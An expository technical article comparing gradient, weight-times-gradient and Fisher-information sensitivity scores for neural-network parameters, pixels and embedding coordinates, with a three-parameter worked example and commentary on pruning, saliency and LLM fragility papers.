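# First-order influence and Fisher-based sensitivity scores for individual neural-network parameters and inputs

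## What it means to score a single parameter or input

Sensitivity scores rank the parts of a trained neural network, or of its input, by how much a small change to each one would matter. A part may be a single weight, a single pixel of an image, or one coordinate of the vector that represents a word. Researchers compute most of these scores from gradients, the same derivatives used in training. *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models* (2025) mentions uses that include protecting what a model learned from earlier tasks, compressing models, and selecting which parameters to fine-tune. *Breach in the Shield* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the scores to look for the parameters, pixels and word-vector coordinates at which large language models are most fragile.

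How much a change matters depends on which change one makes and on what one measures afterwards. The literature is not consistent about either.

### From inputs and parameters to probabilities

A classifier or language model is a function of an input x, such as an image or a sentence, and a list of parameters θ, the numbers set by training. Its output is a probability P(y | x, θ) for each possible answer y, and these probabilities add up to 1. Sensitivity analysis starts from the trained network and considers small changes to x or θ. *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Shu and Zhu, 2019) uses one framework for changes to x, to θ, or to both at once.

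The probabilities appear only at the last step. Before it, the network produces one unrestricted real number for each answer, the logit. In a language model the answers are tokens, the words and pieces of words that make up its vocabulary. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives typical sizes: a vector of, for instance, 512 or 768 numbers represents each position in the text, and a matrix multiplication converts it into one logit for each of 30,000 to 100,000 or more tokens. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

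P(y) = exp(z_y) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The output probabilities depend only on differences between logits. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and raising a single logit shrinks all the other probabilities by a common factor.

The analyst can also choose which outputs count as possible answers. For multiple-choice questions, Dai and colleagues keep only the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D", which reduces a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens to four classes and makes the computation much easier. But a weight that mainly shifts probability among the other tokens will then look unimportant.

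### What counts as one parameter, pixel or coordinate

A parameter is a single stored number: an entry of a weight matrix, a bias, or one of the scales and offsets with which a normalisation layer adjusts its output. Each parameter is usually used in one place in the network, but *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) notes that some language models use the same matrix to embed tokens and, transposed, to produce the logits. The gradient for each parameter in that matrix is the sum of the contributions from both uses.

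A pixel in a colour image has three values, for red, green and blue, so a change to one pixel is a vector of three numbers. Shu and Zhu scored square windows centred on each pixel, with sides of 1, 3, 5 and 7 pixels. The vulnerable areas on their maps grew with the window, so a "pixel score" is incomplete without the window size.

A token can't be changed by a small amount such as 0.01, so text inputs are scored through their embeddings. The network first looks up each token in an embedding matrix. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) writes this matrix with one column of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary. An embedding coordinate is one of those d numbers at one position in the input. Changing it affects only that occurrence of the token, whereas changing the matrix entry is a change to a parameter and affects the token wherever it occurs. Changing an embedding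 coordinate generally produces a vector that doesn't belong to any real token, so a high score for that coordinate concerns an input that no user could type.

### The objective and the perturbation

The quantity whose change one measures is the objective, f. Nearly always it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of one answer:

f = −log P(y | x, θ)

f is 0 when the model gives the answer a probability of 1, 0.51 at a probability of 0.6, and 1.20 at 0.3. If the answer is the correct label, f is the cross-entropy loss that training minimises, whereas f for the predicted label measures how confident the model is in its prediction. Shu and Zhu use the correct label to look for odd training images and the predicted label to look for vulnerable pixels. Dai and colleagues use the predicted label. The choice makes no difference when the model's prediction is correct. When the prediction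 is wrong, a rise in f computed with the predicted label may well be an improvement.

Three kinds of perturbation, or change to a parameter, are common. An additive perturbation moves a parameter from θ to θ + δ. A proportional perturbation multiplies it by 1 + ε, so large weights move further than small ones. Zeroing replaces it with 0, as pruning does when it deletes weights to make a model smaller. This is an additive perturbation with δ = −θ, which may not be small. Adding 0.1 changes a weight of 0.5 by 20 percent and a weight of 50 by 0.2 percent, so "the same small change" is ambiguous unless one specifies the kind of perturbation.

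### Gradients and Taylor expansion

A partial derivative is the rate at which f changes when one coordinate moves and all the others stay put, and the gradient is the list of all the partial derivatives. Blondel and Roulet (2024), in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, show how these give approximations to f near the present point. For a single parameter with first derivative g and second derivative h, the approximation is

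f(θ + δ) ≈ f(θ) + gδ + ½hδ²

Stopping after gδ gives the first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces the curve with its tangent. Keeping ½hδ² gives the second-order expansion, which allows for curvature. When many parameters move together, h becomes a matrix, the Hessian, whose off-diagonal entries measure how the effect of changing one parameter depends on another. First-order scores omit both curvature and these interactions.

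For softmax outputs, raising the logit of a rival answer increases f at a rate equal to the rival's probability. Raising the logit of the chosen answer decreases f at a rate of 1 − P, where P is the chosen answer's probability. A parameter's logit sensitivities are the rates at which each logit changes when the parameter changes. To get the derivative of f with respect to the parameter, multiply the derivative of f with respect to each logit by the parameter's sensitivity for that logit, then sum over all the logits.

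If three classes have probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the chosen answer is class 1, raising the logit of class 2 by 0.1 changes f by 0.031, close to the first-order estimate of 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.030. Raising the same logit by 2 changes f by 1.07, but the first-order estimate is only 0.60. The second-order estimate is 1.02. The gradient gives accurate estimates for small steps, but one has to test its accuracy for a step as large as deleting a weight.

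### Measuring a change in the whole distribution

The objective follows one answer. To measure how far all the probabilities have moved, the usual tool is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the distribution before the perturbation and Q the distribution after it,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_y P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q generally changes the value, so it is not a distance in the strict sense, though the order hardly matters for small changes.

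KL divergence also grows differently from f. *LK Losses* (2026) derives its gradient with respect to the logits of the second distribution, Q, as Q − P. This gradient vanishes at the unperturbed model, where Q equals P, so the leading term of the divergence is quadratic in the step. In the example, raising the logit of class 2 by 0.1 gives a divergence of about 0.00106. Raising it by 0.01 gives about 0.0000105, which is about a hundred times smaller, while the change in f is only about ten times smaller. A fair comparison therefore has to square the change in f.

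### Three questions about one perturbation

With these tools one can put three different questions about the same small perturbation:

- How much does the loss change?
- How much does the whole output distribution change?
- What share of that change concerns the chosen answer?

The output distribution can change substantially while the loss stays the same. For example, if the probabilities go from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), the KL divergence is 0.22, but the loss for class 1 stays at 0.51 because the probability of that class is unchanged. The gradient measures the change in the loss, and Fisher information measures how far the output distribution moves. First-order local influence, a measure from information geometry, is the largest squared change in the objective per squared unit of movement of the distribution.

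Published work often justifies an importance score by how much a parameter affects the model's predictive distribution, but computes the score from observed data. *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models* describes an influential parameter as one whose change significantly alters the predictive distribution, then calculates importance on the training set of a given task. *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) justifies its measure by the KL divergence and estimates it from observed data. *FisherEdit* (2026), a method for changing individual facts in a language model, squares the gradient of the loss on 1,000 labelled exam questions and describes the result as importance "measured from the model's original predictive behavior". A squared loss gradient on a given label is evidence about the loss on that label. It may also approximate the change in the predictive distribution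 reasonably well, but that needs separate evidence.

In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Dai and colleagues object that ordinary gradient scores use only the predicted answer and neglect the probabilities of the rest. They compare a model that gives its predicted answer a probability of 0.9 with one that gives it 0.3 and the other answers 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2. They correctly point out that a small disturbance could change the second model's answer, but the gradient already differs between the two cases. By the softmax rule, f falls at a rate of 0.1 per unit of the predicted answer's logit in the first model and 0.7 in the second. However, the gradient of f does not capture shifts in probability among the other answers.

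### An example with three parameters

One small example is enough to keep the questions apart. The model gives three classes the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the objective is minus the log-probability of class 1. Three of its parameters are of interest:

| Parameter | Value | Logit sensitivities (class 1, class 2, class 3) |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | (1, 0, 0) |
| b | 50 | (0.01, 0, 0) |
| c | 0.2 | (0, 1, −3) |

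Parameter b is parameter a expressed in different units, like a length in centimetres instead of metres. Its value is a hundred times larger, and a unit change in it has a hundredth of the effect. Adding 0.1 to a raises the logit of class 1 by 0.1, while adding 0.1 to b raises it by 0.001. Increasing either parameter by 1 percent raises the logit by 0.005. Parameter c does not affect the logit of class 1. Increasing c raises the logit of class 2 and lowers the logit of class 3 three times as fast.

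For equal small additive steps, these parameters rank differently under each of the three questions. The order is a, b, c by change in the loss and c, a, b by movement of the whole distribution. When they are ranked by the share of that movement that concerns class 1, a and b tie for first and c is last.

Like the example with a and b, real networks contain parameters on very different scales. Shu and Zhu point to the weights in a convolution layer, which slides small filters over an image, and the shifts and scales in a batch normalisation layer, which standardises the signals passing through it. They argue that there is no uniform rule for putting the two on a common scale, so a ranking that depends on units can mislead.

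### The abbreviation "FI"

"FI" means different things in different papers, and sometimes within the same paper. In *Fisher information flow in artificial neural networks* (2025) and *Understanding Latent Diffusability via Fisher Geometry* (2026) it stands for Fisher information. Shu and Zhu use it for first-order local influence, as do Dai and colleagues, though not consistently. The introduction of Dai and colleagues' 2025 preprint describes the damage from zeroing the 1 percent of parameters with the highest "Fisher Information (FI)". Soon afterwards the preprint presents its measure as "FI, First order local Influence", and a later image experiment computes a "Feature Importance (FI)" for each pixel. The numbers come from the local influence formula, and the preprint's discussion of limitations lists Fisher information as a separate method that requires more computation. The 2026 version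 keeps only "First order local Influence".

The mix-up matters because local influence has Fisher information in its denominator. Parameter c, for example, has the highest Fisher information of the three parameters above and the lowest local influence. From here on, FI means only first-order local influence, and "score" means a sensitivity score, although statisticians also use the word for the derivative of a log-probability.

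## The gradient, and the gradient multiplied by the weight

The simplest sensitivity score for a parameter is the partial derivative of the objective with respect to it, g = ∂f/∂θ. If g is negative, increasing the parameter makes the chosen answer more likely. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, gives this score for every parameter and input coordinate in a single backward pass.

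In the three-parameter example, the derivatives of f with respect to the three logits are (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1). Multiplying them by each parameter's logit sensitivities and adding up gives the gradients:

- a: −0.4 × 1 = −0.4
- b: −0.4 × 0.01 = −0.004
- c: 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0

The score for b is a hundredth of the score for a, purely because of the units. The score for c is zero because its effects through classes 2 and 3 cancel.

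### Saliency maps and the choice of output

A saliency map shows the absolute gradient at each pixel of an image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the derivative of one class's logit with respect to every pixel value and kept the largest absolute value among the three colour channels. They reasoned by analogy with a linear model, where the logit is a weighted sum of pixels and the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. Near a given image, the gradient serves as those weights. The maps contain some information about where an object is. Simonyan and colleagues used them to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet contest with an error of 46.4 percent, without training on object positions. The winner, which trained on positions, had an error of 29.9 percent.

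They preferred logits to probabilities because they wanted to isolate one class, and a class's probability can also rise when the logits of its rivals fall. But a parameter that raises all three logits equally has a logit gradient of 1 and leaves every probability unchanged. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, point out that two networks can therefore give the same probabilities near some input and still have very different logit gradients. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with an image classifier by adding the same function of one corner of a late layer to every logit. This badly distorted the maps based on logits but didn't change the probabilities or the maps based on them.

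The gradient of a class's probability measures sensitivity for that class relative to the other classes. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves this for Grad-CAM, which builds its maps from gradients at an inner layer. The map for a class's probability is a weighted sum of the differences between that class's logit map and those of the other classes, so regions that support two classes equally tend to cancel out.

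The gradient of −log P is minus the gradient of P, divided by P. On a single input, the two gradients rank all coordinates identically. When gradients are averaged over many inputs, using −log P gives more weight to inputs where the chosen answer has a low probability. In preliminary tests, Lerma and Lucas mostly saw no noticeable difference between the resulting maps.

Dai and colleagues compare FI with a "saliency map" that they attribute to Simonyan and colleagues, but the formula they print comes from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). That paper introduced the map for choosing pixels to attack. The map sets a coordinate's score to zero if increasing the coordinate lowers the target class's probability. Otherwise, it multiplies the derivative of that probability by the absolute value of the sum of the derivatives for all other classes. Since the probabilities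 add up to 1, these two factors are equal in size, so each nonzero score is the square of the target class's derivative.

Dai and colleagues replace the probabilities with −log P, so this simplification no longer holds, but the rule about signs still applies. Parameter a then scores zero because increasing it helps the chosen answer, even though decreasing it does harm. Their complaint that saliency maps discard many gradients is valid for the attacker's map, but not for the original, which uses absolute values.

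### The Jacobian norm

To score several coordinates together, such as the three colour values of a pixel, one can square their gradients, add them and take the square root. Dai and colleagues call this the Jacobian norm. For a single coordinate it is the absolute value of the gradient, and for a, b and c together it is almost exactly 0.4. Adding coordinates to a group can never lower its norm, so comparing groups of different sizes favours the larger ones.

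*Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) combines the derivatives of all the class probabilities with respect to all the input coordinates into one norm. When independent random noise of small variance ε is added to every coordinate, the expected squared change in the probabilities is ε times the square of this norm. Across thousands of image classifiers, a lower average norm was associated with a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. A version based on logits predicted test performance less well.

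Parameter c scores zero in the one-answer version, but it scores higher than a in the original formula of Novak and colleagues, applied to parameters instead of inputs. The three probabilities change at rates (0.24, −0.18, −0.06) with respect to a and (0, 0.3, −0.3) with respect to c, and the norms of these vectors are 0.31 and 0.42. Dai and colleagues object that the Jacobian norm neglects the other answers, which is true of the version they print but not of the original.

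### Weight times gradient as the effect of deletion

For a deleted weight, with δ = −θ, the first-order Taylor expansion gives

f(0) − f(θ) ≈ −θg

Deleting a weight therefore changes the objective by an estimated −θg, where θg is the weight times its gradient. The table compares this estimate with the exact change, assuming the logit sensitivities stay constant as the weight goes to zero.

| Parameter | Value | Gradient | Weight × gradient | Estimated change in f when zeroed | Exact change |
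|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.231 |
| b | 50 | −0.004 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.231 |
| c | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.027 |

Now a and b have the same score, as they should, since deleting either one lowers the logit of class 1 by 0.5. In general, changing a weight's units so that its value becomes k times larger makes its gradient k times smaller, so the product stays the same. Moving the zero point, however, changes the product. If the software stores a scale factor of 1.2 as 0.2, its distance from 1, the gradient is the same but the product is six times smaller.

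The idea goes back to the late 1980s, when Mozer and Smolensky's *Skeletonization* estimated how much worse a network would do without a given unit. Measuring this directly takes one pass through the training data per unit. Instead, they attached an imaginary gate to each unit, equal to 1 when the unit is present and 0 when it is absent, and used the derivative of the error with respect to the gate, evaluated at 1, to estimate the effect of closing it.

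In *SNIP*, Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018) put such a gate c on every weight θ, so that the network uses cθ instead of θ. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to c, at c = 1, is θg. The SNIP score is |θg| divided by the sum of |θg| over all weights; dividing by this sum doesn't affect the ranking. Lee and colleagues computed the score before training, on a single batch of 100 or 128 examples, then deleted the low-scoring weights and trained the rest. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) used the same score to find circuits, the parts of an image network that produce a particular feature.

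### Weight times gradient as sensitivity to proportional change

The same product appears if one describes a weight by its logarithm. Let u = log|θ|, for a weight that isn't zero. Then θ = ±exp(u), with the sign held fixed, and the derivative of θ with respect to u is θ itself. By the chain rule,

∂f/∂u = θg

Adding a small ε to u multiplies the weight by about 1 + ε, so the weight times the gradient measures sensitivity to proportional change. Increasing either a or b by 1 percent lowers f by about 0.002.

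Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, study this score in large language models. They define it with a minus sign, WAG = −θg, which makes it equal to the estimated rise in loss on deletion. They prove three theorems:

- WAG is minus the gradient of the loss with respect to log|θ|, provided θ is not zero.
- If each weight θᵢ changes to θᵢ(1 + εᵢ), the loss changes by −Σ εᵢWAGᵢ, plus an error of the order of the squared length of ε.
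- Among all proportional changes ε of length r, the largest first-order rise in loss is r times the length of the WAG vector. It occurs when ε points in exactly the opposite direction to that vector.

In the example, the WAG vector is (0.2, 0.2, 0), with length 0.283. For r = 0.01, the worst proportional change shrinks a and b by 0.7 percent each, leaves c unchanged, and raises the loss by about 0.0028.

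The theorems are correct, but they don't show that WAG is a better measure of importance than the gradient. The proof of the third theorem would also work for additive perturbations of length r, and the worst direction would then be the plain gradient. The appropriate score depends on the expected perturbation. Floating-point rounding produces errors roughly proportional to a weight's size, whereas rounding a block of weights to evenly spaced values produces errors of similar absolute size. If a weight is exactly zero, its product with the gradient is also zero, however steep the gradient. This is correct for deletion, because removing the weight changes nothing, but it ignores any effect of additive noise.

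Datta and colleagues also use the third theorem to explain why zeroing the weights with extreme scores makes a model collapse. But the theorem covers only small ε, and zeroing a weight means ε = −1, so support for that claim has to come from their masking experiments.

### Signs and averages

A signed score separates deletions that should raise the loss from those that should lower it, while an absolute score counts both as important. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) scored feature maps, the outputs of individual image filters, by multiplying each output by its gradient. They got better accuracy when they pruned by the absolute score, even though pruning by the signed score first removes the maps that appear to do harm.

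Signs matter even more when averaging over examples. Suppose a weight of 0.5 has a gradient of −0.4 on one input and 0.4 on another. The products are −0.2 and 0.2, so their average is 0, while the average of their absolute values is 0.2. To first order, deleting the weight leaves the average loss unchanged, as the signed average predicts, but it still changes the loss on each input, which only the absolute average reflects.

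This cancellation is typical after training, because at a minimum of the training loss the average gradient over the training set is zero for every parameter. Le Cun, Denker and Solla therefore dropped the first-order term in *Optimal Brain Damage* and scored each weight by ½hθ², where h is the second derivative. Molchanov and colleagues kept the first-order term but took its absolute value on each example before averaging. If the products follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, this average is about 0.8σ, so it measures how much the products vary between examples.

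Lee and colleagues take the absolute value after averaging the loss over the batch. This is reasonable before training, when the average gradient is generally far from zero. For a fully trained network evaluated on its training data, the result may be mostly noise.

### Why confident outputs have small gradients

The gradient of −log P with respect to any parameter is a sum over the rival answers. Each term is a rival's probability times the difference between its logit sensitivity and that of the chosen answer. The rivals' probabilities add up to 1 − P, so the gradient can't exceed 1 − P times the largest of these differences. The gradient for parameter a is −0.4 when P is 0.6, and would be −0.0001 if P were 0.9999.

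A large perturbation can change f a lot even when the gradient is this small. Suppose P is 0.9999 and a weight of 20 affects only the logit of the chosen answer, which rises by 1 for each unit of the weight. Weight times gradient predicts that deleting the weight will raise f by 0.002. The deletion actually lowers the logit by 20 and raises f by about 10.8, because f is nearly flat at the starting point and gets steeper as the logit falls.

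Averages over examples have the same problem, because inputs on which the model is already confident contribute almost nothing. Mozer and Smolensky encountered a version of it with squared error. They trained a small network on 16 cases, 15 of which followed a rule. One hidden unit handled the rule and another handled the exception. The network learned the exception last, so its remaining error was largest there. With squared error, the exception unit scored slightly higher than the rule unit, 0.033 against 0.029. With absolute error, whose derivative with respect to the output doesn't shrink as the error does, the rule unit scored 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17.

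Novak and colleagues found that some misclassified images had Jacobian norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones. When a model is confidently wrong, the gradient of −log P is tiny for the predicted label but large for the correct one.

### When one answer is enough

Lerma and Lucas show that the change in the chosen answer's probability is enough to compute the change in the loss. Dai and colleagues object that the gradient of −log P does not capture shifts in probability among the other answers.

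That omission is appropriate when only one answer matters, as when asking whether pruning will raise the loss on labelled data or which pixels support the label "dog", but it is a problem when asking whether the prediction will change. Lowering a by 0.7 or raising c by 0.7 makes class 2 the most probable class, although the gradient for c is zero. A better objective here is the difference between the logits of the two leading classes, which has a gradient of 1 for a and −1 for c. If the model generates text by sampling from all its probabilities, that difference is not enough either, and the score has to account for the whole distribution.

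## Fisher information: how far the output distribution moves

To account for every possible answer, one can compute the log-probability gradient for each answer, square it, and average the squares using the model's own probabilities as weights. This average is the Fisher information. For one parameter θᵢ and one input x,

Fᵢ = Σ_y P(y | x, θ) (∂ log P(y | x, θ) / ∂θᵢ)²

Without the squares, the average would always be zero. Each term would be P(y) times the derivative of log P(y), which equals the derivative of P(y), and these derivatives sum to zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Since the mean is zero, the average of the squares, which is the Fisher information, is the variance of the derivative of log P(y).

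For all parameters together, the same average gives a matrix:

F = Σ_y P(y | x, θ) ∇log P(y | x, θ) ∇log P(y | x, θ)ᵀ

The entry in row i and column j of the Fisher matrix is the average product of the log-probability gradients for parameters i and j. The Fisher diagonal contains each parameter's score. The matrix for a whole dataset is the average of the matrices for its inputs. Unlike the empirical Fisher, this calculation does not use the labels in the data.

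In the three-parameter example, increasing a raises the log-probability of class 1 at a rate of 0.4 and lowers those of classes 2 and 3 at a rate of 0.6 each. The Fisher information of a is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.6² + 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.24.

| Parameter | Log-probability gradients (class 1, class 2, class 3) | Gradient of f | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0.4, −0.6, −0.6) | −0.4 | 0.24 |
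| b | (0.004, −0.006, −0.006) | −0.004 | 0.000024 |
| c | (0, 1, −3) | 0 | 1.2 |

Parameter c now ranks first, although its gradient is zero. The gradient of f depends only on class 1, and c hardly affects the probability of class 1. But raising c by 0.1 changes the probabilities from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.597, 0.330, 0.074), so class 3 loses about a quarter of its probability to class 2.

The Fisher diagonal is more sensitive to units than the gradient because it uses the squared gradient. A change of units by a factor of 100 changes the gradient by a factor of 100 and its square by a factor of 10,000, so parameter b scores 10,000 times lower than a.

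### The variance of the logit sensitivities

For a softmax output there is a simpler way to get these numbers. Write j_y for the logit sensitivity of answer y, and recall that log P(y) = z_y − log Σ_k exp(z_k). Differentiating with respect to the parameter gives

∂ log P(y) / ∂θᵢ = j_y − Σ_k P(k) j_k

The last sum is the average logit sensitivity under the model's probabilities. Squaring the difference and averaging over y gives the variance of the logit sensitivities, so Fᵢ = Var(j). Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity Through the Lens of Fisher*, prove this along with an equivalent form based on pairs of answers:

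Fᵢ = ½ Σ_y Σ_k P(y) P(k) (j_y − j_k)²

A parameter that raises all logits equally has a Fisher information of zero, as it should. For c, the pair of classes 1 and 2 contributes 0.18, classes 1 and 3 contribute 0.54, and classes 2 and 3 contribute 0.48. The two pairs that include class 3 account for 85 percent of the total, even though class 3 has a probability of only 0.1, because c moves its logit so much.

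If a parameter has low Fisher information, its gradient is small for any answer that isn't very unlikely. This is because Fᵢ includes the term P g² for the chosen answer, so |g| can't exceed √(Fᵢ/P). A small gradient doesn't imply low Fisher information, as c shows. Zhang and colleagues extend this reasoning to several ways of training language models, showing that a parameter's expected gradient is at most √Fᵢ times a number that depends on the training signal. In reinforcement learning, that number is the root mean square, over prompts, of the reward's standard deviation for each prompt. It is at most 0.5 when answers are scored only as right or wrong. They use the bound to explain why training mostly changes a small share of the parameters.

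Like the gradient, Fisher information shrinks as the model's predictions become more confident. For a parameter that affects only one logit, with a sensitivity of 1, the Fisher information is P(1 − P), where P is the probability of the corresponding output. It is 0.24 at P = 0.6 and about 0.0001 at P = 0.9999.

### Why the KL divergence is about half of δᵀFδ

Let K(δ) be the KL divergence from the original distribution to the one after adding a small vector δ to the parameters:

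K(δ) = Σ_y P_θ(y) [log P_θ(y) − log P_{θ+δ}(y)]

A second-order Taylor expansion around δ = 0 needs three ingredients:

1. The value K(0) is zero, because the two distributions are the same.
2. The gradient at zero is −Σ_y P(y) ∇log P(y). This is zero too, since the log-probability gradients average out.
3. The matrix of second derivatives at zero is −Σ_y P(y) ∇²log P(y). Differentiating log P twice gives ∇²log P = ∇²P / P − ∇log P ∇log Pᵀ. When one multiplies by P and adds up over the answers, the first part becomes the second derivative of the total probability, which is always 1, so it vanishes. The second part, with the minus sign in front, gives F.

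The expansion is therefore

KL(P_θ ‖ P_{θ+δ}) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

*Where to Adapt Matters* gives the conditions for this result, mainly that the probabilities vary smoothly with the parameters and that the same answers remain possible after a small change in them. Softmax gives every answer a nonzero probability, so the second condition holds.

Adding 0.1 to a should produce a divergence of ½ × 0.24 × 0.1² = 0.0012, and the exact value is 0.00119. For the same change to c, the estimate is 0.0060 and the exact value is 0.0056. For a larger step of 1 in c, the formula gives 0.6 in either direction, but the actual divergence is 0.35 when c rises and 1.00 when it falls. This asymmetry comes from the third-order term, which depends on how skewed the logit sensitivities are.

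Fisher information takes all answers into account, but like the gradient, it is reliable only for small changes, so it can badly misestimate the effect of deleting a weight from a confident model. For the weight of 20 in the earlier example, where P is 0.9999, the formula gives a divergence of 0.02, but the actual value is about 10.8.

### F as a measure of distance between models

The ordinary squared length of a step δ is the sum of its squared coordinates. It treats a change of 0.1 in a as equal to a change of 0.1 in b, even though the change in a affects the output a hundred times more. The quantity δᵀFδ is a squared length based on the output instead. Raising a by 0.1 changes the model in the same way as raising b by 10, and δᵀFδ is 0.0024 for both steps.

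The length of a given change therefore does not depend on units, even though the diagonal entries do. Martens (2014) explains in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* that this is because the KL divergence depends only on the predicted distributions, not on how the model is parameterized. He also notes that KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) have the same second-order term, so for small steps the divergence behaves like half a squared distance. Natural gradient descent, a training method introduced by Shun-ichi Amari, uses this distance to define the steepest direction.

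A result by Nikolai Chentsov gives another reason to choose F. Suppose we split the answer "dog" into two labels and choose between them by a coin toss independent of the model. This adds no information about the model, so it shouldn't change any distances. Chentsov proved that, apart from a scale factor, the distance based on Fisher information is the only one of its type that always meets this requirement.

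Adding up small steps along the shortest path gives the Fisher–Rao distance between two distributions P and Q:

d(P, Q) = 2 arccos Σ_y √(P(y) Q(y))

Between (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), d is 0.658. Half its square is 0.216, close to the KL divergence of 0.220.

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) used this distance to compare ten language models with different architectures. For each model, Picozzi computed the distances between its next-token distributions on 200 pieces of text, then checked whether other models ranked the pairs of texts in the same order. The average rank correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.62 for distances between middle-layer activations, the vectors that the models compute internally. Activations can be written in different coordinates without affecting any output, so their ordinary distances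 are partly arbitrary.

F measures the distance between outputs on the chosen inputs, not between parameters, so two very different sets of parameters can be at distance zero if they give the same probabilities on those inputs.

### Fisher information for inputs

The derivation never uses the fact that θ is a parameter. Replacing it with the input x gives a matrix whose diagonal scores each pixel value or embedding coordinate. If J is the table of logit sensitivities, with one row for each answer and one column for each coordinate, the matrix is

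F = Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J

Here p is the vector of output probabilities and diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The same formula works for parameters and activations. A pixel value with logit sensitivities (1, 0, 0) would have a Fisher information of 0.24, the same as parameter a.

The matrix in the middle has rank one less than the number of classes, so the rank of F on a single input can't exceed that. With three classes and an image of 10,000 pixel values, at least 9,998 independent directions have no effect on the divergence at second order. Averaging over many inputs usually raises the rank of the matrix for parameters, but for pixels one normally wants the sensitivity of one particular image, so the matrix stays very far from full rank.

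### Generated text

A language model's answer is usually a sequence of tokens, and there are too many possible sequences to list. But the Fisher information of a sequence is the expected sum of the Fisher information of its tokens. The log-probability of a sequence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, so the log-probability gradient is also a sum. Squaring that sum gives a squared term for each token and a cross term for each pair of tokens.

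The cross terms vanish on average. Once the text before the later token is fixed, the earlier token's gradient is also fixed, while the later token's gradient averages to zero over the model's choices for that token. Zhang and colleagues point out that this cancellation holds in expectation, not for each response. It also requires that the tokens be sampled from the model. Longer responses tend to have more Fisher information because they contain more tokens, so the scores partly depend on response length.

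Zhang and colleagues suggest that Fisher information is so low for most parameters because changing a parameter shifts the logits of likely next tokens by similar amounts. After "She drank a cup of", for example, a change that favours liquids would raise the logits of both "tea" and "coffee" and hardly affect their relative probabilities.

To test this, they used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, to solve maths problems. At each of 1,600 positions in the model's responses, they drew eight pairs of possible next tokens according to the model's probabilities and another eight uniformly from the vocabulary. For each pair, they computed half the squared difference between the two tokens' logit sensitivities, averaged over all parameters.

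| | Model's probabilities (millionths) | Uniform reference (millionths) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.19 | 141.21 | 0.16 |
| After 1,000 steps | 10.71 | 242.76 | 0.04 |

The ratio was even lower among the 95 percent of parameters with the least Fisher information, at 0.07 before training and 0.03 afterwards. The values after training are averages over four runs.

This clearly shows that Fisher information is much lower than it would be if all tokens were equally likely, but it is weaker evidence that different likely tokens respond alike. The experiment keeps pairs in which both draws give the same token, and the difference for those pairs is zero. If one token has a probability of 0.9, at least 81 percent of the pairs drawn from the model will be identical, while almost none will be under the uniform distribution. The expected ratio would then be below 0.2 even if sensitivity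 had nothing to do with probability. If training makes the model more confident, the ratio will fall further for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison changes both how concentrated the probabilities are and which tokens receive them. Leaving out identical pairs would separate the two effects.

### The Hessian and the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix

F is the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence, whereas the Hessian contains the second derivatives of the loss. For f = −log P(y), the chain rule splits the Hessian into two parts:

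∇²f = Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J + Σ_k (p_k − t_k) ∇²z_k

Here t_k is 1 for the chosen answer and 0 for all others. The first part, the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, contains the curvature from the softmax and the logarithm. The second part contains the curvature of the logits as functions of the parameters.

For this loss, the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix is exactly the Fisher matrix. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) explains that the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits don't depend on the label, so it doesn't matter whether the label comes from the data or the model. The same is true for squared error, but not for every objective. For example, the difference between two logits has zero second derivatives with respect to the logits, so its generalised Gauss–Newton matrix is zero, while F generally isn't.

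The Hessian equals F when the second part vanishes. This happens in three cases:

- The logits are linear functions of the parameters. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes the Gauss–Newton matrix as the Hessian of a network that one has replaced with its linear approximation.
- The model gives every correct answer a probability of 1, so that p_k − t_k is zero. Martens makes this point for a network that predicts every training case perfectly.
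- The model's probabilities match the true frequencies of the labels for each input. The differences p_k − t_k then average to zero over the labels, and the average Hessian equals the average F.

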